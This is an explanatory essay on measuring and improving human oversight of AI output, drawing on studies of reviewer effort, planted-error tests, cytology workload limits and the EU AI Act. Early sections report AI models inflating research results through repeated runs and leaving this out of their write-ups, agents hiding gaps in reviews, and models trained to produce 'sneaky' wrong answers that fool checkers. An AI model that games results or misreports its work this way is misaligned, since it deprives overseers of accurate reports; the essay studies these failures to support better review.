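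Research write-ups are harder to check in this way. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which two models tried to invent a better way to train an existing AI model. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain from a recent human method, after adjustment for slower training, and Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

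Both models had made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs. Results vary randomly from run to run, so the best of many will look good even if the method does nothing. If the scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will beat the true average by about 1.5 points.

A reviewer can allow for this if she knows there were ten runs. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats in its write-up only in passing and for only some measures, and Sol didn't mention them. Fable 5 had written in its working notes that its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it left this out of the write-up.

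The write-ups also described the methods in detail without making clear that they did little or came from earlier work. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher with a method based partly on the human one, and its write-up left that out too. Owen and Bye note that such statements weren't directly untrue. They take more work to review because a reviewer can check every sentence, find nothing false, and still believe that the model invented something useful. To discover that it didn't, she has to read the logs, repeat the experiment and search the literature. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would need to check all of the AI's research carefully, which makes using it less valuable.

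### Stated uncertainty

A caveat in an AI system's report is more useful to the analyst reviewing it when it identifies a specific claim to check. If the system writes "I inferred that the subsidy caused the rise", she can investigate that claim. She can't act on "Some figures may contain inaccuracies", because it is true of almost every report.

Suppose a draft has 60 figures, 6 of them wrong, and the AI system marks 12 as uncertain. If the marks are good, those 12 might include 5 of the 6 errors, and a reviewer could find most of the errors with a fifth of the checking. If the system marks figures at random, the 12 will include about one error. If it marks all 60, the reviewer still has to check every figure.

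Even when the system marks its uncertain figures well, the analyst can still miss an error. The 48 unmarked figures now contain only one, and it is easier to miss because errors among them are rarer than before. It is also likely to be an error the system can't flag. A system that has misread a column heading hasn't detected the mistake, so it will probably present the 52,000 with full confidence. The marks help the analyst decide which figures to check first, but they are a poor reason to leave the rest unchecked.

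### Links, explanations and the cost of checking

A link to the source changes the reviewer's job from searching to comparing. A link to the 52,000 figure helps the analyst much more if it also shows the column heading.

Explanations often don't help in the same way. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work in which explanations failed to reduce people's overreliance on AI, or increased it, because people took the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI was competent.

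A simple model shows how both results can be true. Let p be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that a claim is wrong, L the cost of missing the error, and c the cost of checking. If she is trying to save effort overall, she will check only when:

p × L > c

Suppose an analyst thinks a claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, and an error would take her an hour to fix later. Checking is then worth up to 3 minutes of her time, so she skips a check that takes 5. If the system links to the source and this cuts the check to one minute, the check is worth doing. But if the system also adds a persuasive paragraph that lowers her estimate of the risk to 1%, checking is worth only 36 seconds, and she skips it again, even though the claim is no more likely to be right.

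Experiments support this account. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had 731 people solve mazes with a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. How much people overrelied on it depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was and how much money was at stake. They seemed to be weighing the effort of checking against the benefit. Mazes are unusually easy to check, because anyone can follow a highlighted path and see whether it hits a wall. Errors are harder to see in an explanation of why a subsidy raised sales.

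Text that is easier to read can lower vigilance in the same way, because the analyst may assume that a smoothly written sentence is sound. According to Ghosh and colleagues, a survey by Lee et al. found that people with more confidence in AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking, while people with more confidence in their own abilities kept scrutinizing the output.

Developers who improve an AI system's prose should also make the evidence easier to reach, because they should expect people to check less if only the prose improves. Making the system write badly to keep reviewers alert would be a mistake, because bad writing uses up attention that they could spend on the sources.

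### When the system stops to ask

An AI system can spare its user a long review by asking a question before it starts writing. An analyst can answer "Should the sales figures include businesses?" in ten seconds. If the system instead guesses wrong and writes twenty pages, she has to find the mistake and then work out which pages depend on it.

Questions cost attention too. A system that asks about everything can train people to say yes, as Claude Code's permission requests may have done.

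OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra fills in routine gaps from context and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, it can continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If nobody answers, it proceeds on reasonable assumptions where appropriate, but waits for input on consequential decisions. This is the company's account of its own product, but the rule is sensible.

A system that asks questions as it works also has to report what it assumed when no answer came. If the analyst is in a meeting when a question arrives, the system may make an assumption and build ten pages on it. Unless its cover note lists that assumption, she will have to find it in the text, just as if the system had never asked.

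### Prompts that make people question a plan

A developer can make the reviewer answer questions about the work before she accepts it, instead of waiting for the AI system to ask. Researchers call such measures cognitive forcing functions. Ghosh and colleagues tested two of them on plans, the lists of steps that many AI systems now propose before they start work.

They gave 214 people five writing tasks with an AI plan and a draft based on it. In three of the tasks, the plan contained a planted error that carried over into the draft. One plan had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step, and one included irrelevant steps. The researchers divided people into four groups:

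- One group chose a step in the plan and identified what the AI had assumed.
- One group chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- One group answered both kinds of question.
- One group just clicked "Proceed".

Overall workload ratings did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.39), but the prompts may still have added a small amount of effort that the experiment didn't detect. People did rate the assumptions prompt alone as less mentally demanding than the two prompts together.

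Overreliance, which here meant accepting a plan or draft with a planted error, was lowest with the assumptions prompt and highest with the what-if prompt. Only the difference between those two was significant. The assumptions prompt did not significantly reduce overreliance compared with no prompt, which is the comparison an employer would care about, although according to the paper's abstract it reduced overreliance most effectively.

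The assumptions group was the most accurate in the simple comparison, but a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks found the opposite. In that analysis, the odds of accurate feedback with the assumptions prompt were only 0.45 times the odds without a prompt. It also found higher accuracy on tasks that contained errors, although the raw accuracy was lower on those tasks. Both reversals would make sense if the statistical model predicted wrong answers and someone mislabeled its results as being about accurate ones, but this is a guess. If it is right, the assumptions prompt worked better than the main comparison suggests. Until someone settles the question, the experiment is weak evidence for either prompt.

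Interviews with 12 other people suggest how a prompt might help. Both prompts often sent people back to source material they had overlooked. One person, who had skimmed the draft without knowing where to begin, went back to a step in the plan and realized the AI had assumed access to information it didn't have. But another complained that the what-if question "interrupted my thought process".

People were poor judges of which prompt worked. In the main experiment, they rated the two prompts together as more helpful than either one alone, but the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance.

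The prompts also have practical limits. An AI model wrote the multiple-choice answers about assumptions, so it could leave out an important assumption that it had overlooked, although people could also write their own answers. Each person answered the prompts for only five tasks in about an hour, but an analyst who sees the same question fifty times a week may start choosing the first answer.

### Training models to be checkable

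Developers can also train a model to write answers that people find easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics problems. They found that training a model only to get the right answer could make its solutions harder to check.

Their alternative trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, earned rewards for solutions that the verifier rated as correct. In its "helpful" role, the solutions had to actually be correct, and in its "sneaky" role, they had to be wrong. The researchers then retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process.

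As training went on, people working under time limits became better at judging the helpful solutions, even though only a small model had acted as the verifier. They became worse at judging the sneaky ones. So a model can learn to help a checker or to exploit the checker's weaknesses, depending on what its training rewards. The method relied on problems with known answers, and a strategy memo has no known answer.

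*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) takes a different approach to unreported failures, in which the model follows its answer with a separate account of where it fell short of its instructions. Training rewards this "confession" only for honesty and scores the answer separately, so admitting a fault doesn't reduce the model's reward. When GPT-5 Thinking left a shortcoming out of its main answer, it often admitted it in the confession, and training improved this modestly. An analyst could start her review with the faults the model confesses, but she would still need to check the rest of the work because the model doesn't always admit its faults.

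Anthropic and OpenAI have also written down how they want their models to behave. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says that because Claude works so quickly, it may need to "take active steps to make its work overseeable by humans". It also lists being "honest about what you did and didn't do" among the standards of a good professional. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec asks models to express uncertainty, keep within an agreed scope, and control and communicate the side effects of their actions.

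These standards cover most of the differences between the good cover note and the poor one. But they are aims, and models fell well short of them in tests by Smyth and colleagues and by Epoch AI, so a reviewer should judge a system by its record on work like hers.

### AI help for the reviewer

The analyst could also ask another AI system to check the draft before she does. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes a model that OpenAI trained to criticize AI-written code. The model found more bugs than people paid to review code, but it also reported some that didn't exist. People who worked with it caught about as many bugs as the model did alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

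A reviewer who uses an AI assistant also has to check the assistant's work, and how serious a problem this is depends on what the assistant gives her. She can quickly confirm an error it points out, but to confirm a report that it found nothing wrong, she would have to repeat the review. Smyth and colleagues tested agents doing this kind of reviewing, and more than half of the runs had gaps that the agents didn't disclose. When an agent split the work among several subordinate agents, they covered more files, but the misleading reports continued.

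An assistant may also make the same mistakes as the system it checks. Suppose the first system misreads a column heading in 10% of cases, and an independent checker misses a tenth of those errors. Then 1% of cases would contain an unnoticed error. If the checker is a copy of the first system and misreads the same headings, the figure could stay close to 10%, even though the analyst would feel safer.

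She can reduce this risk by asking the assistant to find household sales for both years in the spreadsheet and show her the headings it used, rather than showing it the draft and asking whether the sales figure is right. If it comes back with 44,000, its answer conflicts with the draft, and she knows which two columns to check.

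## How to measure the cost and quality of human oversight

Suppose the analyst's employer wants to know whether AI really saves her two hours on each market report. A short record that combines a time sheet, an effort rating and a count of errors comes much closer to settling that than any one of them alone.

### A record for claims of saved time

The record might look like this for one AI-drafted report that would have taken her three hours to write by hand.

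| What to record | Example | What it can reveal that the other entries miss |
|---|---|---|
| Active time, by person | Analyst 60 minutes, colleague 15 minutes | Work passed to someone else |
| Mental effort | 5 out of 10 for most of the review, 9 for the main table | A short review that was exhausting |
| Share of output checked | 48 of 120 figures traced to a source | A review that was quick because it was thin |
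| Errors caught and missed | 5 caught, and 1 more found by a second reader | Diligent checking that doesn't find the errors |
| Rework | 45 minutes two weeks later, after a client's query | Checks that she put off rather than avoided |
| Effects later in the day | Fatigue 7 out of 10 at five o'clock | Strain that builds up over several reviews |

The report took an hour of the analyst's time at first, but her colleague's reading and the later repair brought the total to two hours. That reduces the saving from two hours to one. Reports written by hand also contain errors and come back with queries, so the employer should keep the same record for a few of those.

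For everyday use, one effort rating straight after the review is enough. The NASA-TLX and response tests are better suited to a study.

A figure should count as checked only if the analyst compared it with its source. *Managing Verification Debt* suggests recording where each important claim came from, whether anyone has checked it, who did so and when. Before starting a stage that depends on an unchecked claim, someone has to check the claim or a named person has to explicitly accept the risk. The analyst's manager would then know before the report went out that 72 figures had not been traced, and could decide whether that mattered.

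The entries are most useful in combination. If the analyst reported low effort, traced most figures and missed few errors, the review was probably easy. If she reported low effort but traced few figures, she probably skimmed. High effort with thorough checking suggests that the review was harder than doing the work herself, even though it took less time. Her fatigue at five o'clock then gives some idea of how many such reviews she can do in a day.

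Missed errors are the hardest to record because the analyst doesn't notice them. Her employer can ask a second person to re-read a sample of her work, or can plant errors and count how many she finds.

### Tests with planted errors

To run a planted-error test, an employer takes work that someone has already verified, adds errors of the kinds AI systems make, and keeps a private list of those errors. Reviewers get the altered work mixed in with their ordinary tasks. The employer counts the planted errors they catch, the ones they miss, and the correct items they wrongly query. The employer also makes sure no planted error reaches a client. Anthropic's test of permission requests worked this way, with one dangerous command planted per person.

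Suppose a reviewer checks 100 AI outputs, 20 of which contain one planted error each. She does this at two speeds, with a fresh set of outputs each time.

| | 10 minutes per output | 6 minutes per output |
|---|---|---|
| Total review time | 1,000 minutes | 600 minutes |
| Errors caught | 16 | 11 |
| Errors let through | 4 | 9 |
| Minutes per error caught | 62.5 | 54.5 |

The faster speed takes fewer minutes per error caught, which makes it look more efficient, but that number can fall just because the reviewer misses the errors that take longest to find. If she spent one minute on each output and caught the two most obvious errors, she would spend only 50 minutes per error caught but miss the other 18.

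It is more useful to compare the extra time with the extra errors caught. Reviewing at the slower speed takes 400 more minutes and catches five more errors, or 80 minutes per extra error. The slower speed is therefore worthwhile if a missed error leads to more than 80 minutes of later work on average. If each missed error takes an hour to fix later, the total time for review and fixes is 1,140 minutes at the faster speed and 1,240 at the slower one. If each takes three hours, the totals are 2,220 and 1,720.

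The totals also leave out effort. If the reviewer rated her effort at 5 out of 10 at the slower speed and 8 at the faster one, her accumulated effort would be 5,000 and 4,800. At the faster speed, she would catch five fewer errors for almost the same total effort.

Twenty planted errors are also too few for a firm conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for her catch rate runs from about 58% to 92% at the slower speed and from 34% to 74% at the faster one. The employer would need about 54 planted errors at each speed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large.

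The catch rate also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. If a reviewer catches 80% of the planted errors and finds 12 real ones, there were probably about 15 real errors (12 ÷ 0.8), and 3 are still in the work. But this assumes that the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones.

Planted errors often aren't representative of real ones, because people can plant only the errors they think of. Changing a digit is easy, but substituting a figure from a plausible but wrong column takes more thought. In a strategy memo, it may be impossible to plant a bad assumption, because competent reviewers could disagree about whether it was an error.

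People miss more errors when errors are rare, so a test in which a fifth of the outputs are wrong will probably overstate the share of errors reviewers would catch if only one output in 200 were wrong. At that more realistic rate, the employer would need 10,800 outputs to include 54 planted errors.

Reviewers may check more carefully than usual if they know they are being tested, and may feel tricked if they find out afterwards. An employer can reduce both problems by telling them that tests will happen but not when.

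### The limit on cervical slides

Laboratories that screen cervical smears have dealt with similar problems for decades. Their cytotechnologists search mostly normal slides for abnormal cells, and a missed abnormality can delay a cancer diagnosis.

In November 1987, a *Wall Street Journal* headline described "Pap mills" whose screeners had an incentive to rush. *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) suggests that the headline helped bring about a 1988 federal law on laboratories, which led to a limit of 100 slides a day.

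Current US regulations, published online in the eCFR, allow one person to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, over a workday of at least eight hours. Someone who screens for four hours may examine 50. The limit applies to a person's total across all the laboratories where they work, and no laboratory may use it as a performance target.

The laboratory must also set a personal limit for each screener, based partly on a re-reading of 10% of the cases the screener judged negative, and reassess it at least every six months. It has to record how many slides each person examined and for how many hours. When a patient turns out to have a serious abnormality, the laboratory re-examines any of her negative slides from the previous five years that it still has. These rules cover time, volume and missed errors, but not mental effort.

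The limit of 100 slides came from expert consensus, according to *Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016), a Food and Drug Administration presentation. New York State has a stricter limit of 80 cervical and other gynecologic slides, or 96 for an accurate screener with the laboratory director's approval (New York State Department of Health, *Specialty Requirements by Category*, 2026). In August 2026, the department proposed raising the limit to 100.

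Computer imaging made the federal limit harder to apply. The ThinPrep Imaging System, which the FDA approved in 2003, selects 22 small areas of each slide for a cytotechnologist to review. If she sees nothing abnormal in them, she can report the slide as negative. Otherwise she examines the whole slide. Laboratories counted these slides differently, so in 2010 the FDA clarified how to count them.

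| What the cytotechnologist examines | Counts as | Time this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Only the areas the computer selected | 0.5 slides | 2.4 minutes |
| Only the whole slide | 1 slide | 4.8 minutes |
| The selected areas, then the whole slide | 1.5 slides | 7.2 minutes |

One person can therefore review up to 200 slides a day if none of them needs a full examination.

### Accuracy at higher speeds

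*Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* (Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2010) tested how faster work with this system affected three cytotechnologists. The cytotechnologists screened at their usual speed for three weeks, then as fast as they felt was safe for another three. For the last two weeks, each aimed for a rate about 15% higher still. Other staff re-read every slide.

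| | Usual speed | Fastest phase |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 87.8 | 118.5 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides examined in full | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides reported as abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| False-negative rate | 3.8% | 7.0% |

By the FDA's method of counting, the fastest phase comes to only about 83 slides a day, well within the legal limit.

The evidence that accuracy fell is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. Misses rose from 11 slides to 21, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). An earlier study estimated that a second reader catches only about 30% of misses, so Elsheikh and colleagues also tripled the counts. They report that the difference was then significant, but tripling the counts adds no evidence.

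The figures for abnormal slides are also inconsistent. In the fastest phase, the counts for the individual screeners add up to 267 out of 3,107 slides, or 8.6%, while a combined table lists 300, or 9.7%. The fall from 10.4% is statistically significant with the lower count but not with the higher one. The screeners also all worked at their usual speed first, so a change in the patients over the eight weeks could have contributed to the fall.

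Other details do suggest less careful screening. Among the borderline slides, the share that tested positive for high-risk types of HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancers, rose from 48% to 59%. The screeners were probably reporting only the clearer cases or, in signal detection terms, using a higher criterion. In interviews, they said they had ignored subtle signs that would normally have made them examine the whole slide.

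The interviews also revealed strain that the slide counts didn't measure. Two of the three used timers to keep up their pace. Sometimes they couldn't tell whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. They needed frequent rests, avoided their coworkers and didn't think they could work this fast routinely. A time sheet would have missed this strain and recorded only that their screening time fell from 7.3 to 6.7 hours a day, which happened partly because they ran out of slides.

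If a second reader catches only 30% of missed slides, re-reading 10% of the negatives is a weak safeguard. If a screener misses ten abnormal slides, a random tenth of her negatives would contain about one of them, and the second reader would have a 30% chance of catching it. The federal rule improves the odds somewhat by requiring laboratories to include higher-risk patients in the re-read.

Elsheikh and colleagues also criticize the trial behind the FDA's higher limit for imaged slides. The trial's highest daily average, 230 slides, came from a screener who worked only 4.5 hours a day. The manufacturer scaled that rate up to eight hours, which assumes the screener would be as productive in the last hour as in the first.

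The American Society of Cytopathology later recommended a lower workload, averaging no more than 70 slides per person per day by the FDA's count, with at most seven hours of screening (Elsheikh, 2015). By the same count, the three screeners had done about 66 at their usual speed.

A newer system from ThinPrep's manufacturer, Hologic, uses AI to pick out suspicious cells and show them in a gallery. The FDA counts each of these reviews as half a slide too. In the study it relied on, the typical times of 12 cytologists ranged from 46 to 148 seconds per case, and the faster ones detected abnormalities about as well as the slower ones.

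That doesn't show what happens when one person speeds up, because the faster cytologists may have been more skilled. Between 31% and 39% of the slides were abnormal, far more than in ordinary screening. The cytologists also weren't reviewing slides for the study full time, so the study couldn't show how accurate they would be after reviewing 200 cases in a day.

In *Impact of the Genius Digital Diagnostics System on workflow and accuracy*, Murphy, Weatherhead and colleagues (2025) compared the AI system with the older imager on the same 1,500 cases. Average review time fell from 138 seconds to 70. Agreement with the original diagnosis on negative cases also fell, from 96.1% to 92.0%, and cytologists sent 247 cases to pathologists, up from 153.

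The pathologists' total time hardly changed, even though they received many more cases, because they spent less time on each one. The extra cases could instead have used up some of the time saved, so employers need to measure each person's active time to tell which happened. Two of the researchers work for Hologic, and the study didn't measure mental effort.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An AI system that only drafts market reports wouldn't normally count as high-risk.

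Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names. When a system identifies people remotely, for example from their faces, two people generally have to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

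Article 14 doesn't set a minimum time for a review or a maximum number of cases per day. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could reasonably include enough time, but the Act doesn't specify this. An employer could give a well-trained reviewer 30 seconds per job applicant without violating any numerical limit in the Act.

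These requirements don't apply yet. The rules for hiring, credit and the Act's other listed uses were due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU then amended the Act, and the changes took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new start date for those uses as 2 December 2027, and Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in products under other EU safety laws.

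### Objections to measuring effort

Workers have good reasons to object when an employer measures their mental effort. A wristband can pick up an illness or a stressful phone call, and a log of every pause is close to surveillance.

However, the most intrusive measures may also be the least useful. The wristbands in the SAP study added so little that an employer could leave them out.

Ratings can be intrusive too if managers see them with names attached, because an analyst who admits she is exhausted may fear looking incompetent. Anonymous team averages would protect her, but they could hide that she is overloaded while her colleagues are fine.

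Cost is a more practical objection. Garousi suggests some signs of strain that software could record cheaply, including review time per item, the number of rounds of prompting and how often people discard suggestions. All of them are ambiguous. For example, a programmer may discard a suggestion immediately because it is obviously useless, or only after half an hour of careful thought. These measures can help an employer decide which reviews to ask about, but they don't show how hard anyone worked.

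Planted-error tests take much more time. In the example with 100 outputs, the two rounds take nearly 27 hours of review, plus the time to prepare the errors. That would be too much for one analyst's market reports, but it could be worthwhile for a bank with 50 reviewers that is about to cut review time from ten minutes to six. Most employers could keep the full record for two weeks a few times a year, and in between rely on active time and a second reading of a small sample.

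People can also game the measures, especially if the results affect pay or staffing. Reviewers rewarded for speed can skim, and those who get credit for each error can report trivial ones. Banning targets doesn't solve the problem. Elsheikh describes laboratories that set personal productivity "expectations" instead of quotas. The three cytotechnologists gave themselves quotas even though the researchers had told them there were none.

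Several measures together are harder to game than one. A reviewer can catch more planted errors by querying everything, but she will also query more correct items. She can leave a document open to look thorough, but that won't help her find its errors.

Effort ratings are easier to exaggerate, because nobody else knows how hard the work felt. Employers should use them to decide when to examine workloads and breaks, not to judge individuals. If reviewers say that six minutes per output is exhausting, an employer can give some of them ten minutes and see whether they catch more planted errors.
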